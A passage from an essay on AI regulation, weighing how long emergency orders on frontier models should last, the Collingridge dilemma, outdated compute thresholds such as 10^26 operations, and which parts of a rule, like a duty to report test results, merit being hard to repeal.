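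If an emergency order expires too soon, companies may resume a dangerous practice while the agency is still writing the permanent rule. But if officials can renew the order indefinitely, it becomes in effect a permanent rule issued without public comment. Interim final rules already show the second problem, because most of them have no expiry date and agencies never finalize many of them. GAO found that agencies cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed from January 2013 to January 2025, so they do not reserve this route for rare cases.

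A workable order on a frontier model would probably last for a few months, allow one renewal on new evidence, and then need court approval or a full rule to continue. This would suit a specific flaw that a developer might repair within weeks, such as the jailbreak reported in June 2026, but it would work much less well for a slowly growing risk.

### The case for rules that are easy to change

Some people see easy reversal as an advantage while so little is known about AI. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to regulate early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that changing course is difficult. He concluded that governments should prefer decisions they can easily correct.

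The compute threshold supports the view that durable rules are too slow for AI. In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 operations looked like a reasonable way to identify the most advanced models, but three years later it misses some of them. If Congress had written that number into a statute, it would probably still be law. By the same reasoning, a government should be able to drop a useless test quickly, because the test takes up time that researchers could spend looking for real dangers.

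Others think agencies should make the first decision slowly. Cato argues that faster rulemaking produces worse analysis and that agencies already face too few barriers. Nielson writes in *Optimal Ossification* that "delay itself can be valuable," apart from the other benefits of procedure. Waiting is most useful when the subject changes slowly enough for officials to learn about it, and a three-year study of 2023's AI models would have taught them little about the models of 2026.

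Easy reversal is a problem because an official can reverse a policy without having learned anything. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty before the government had received a year of regular reports, which might have shown whether the reporting was useful. The APA at least requires an agency to give reasons for a repeal, which an official with new evidence can do well.

Some parts of a rule justify more delay for that protection than others. New evidence can quickly make a threshold or a test method obsolete, so officials should be able to change those in weeks. New evidence is much less likely to show that the government no longer needs to know what the most capable models can do. A duty to report test results can therefore be made hard to repeal with little risk of it becoming outdated, provided that it does not depend on a fixed threshold like 10^26 operations.
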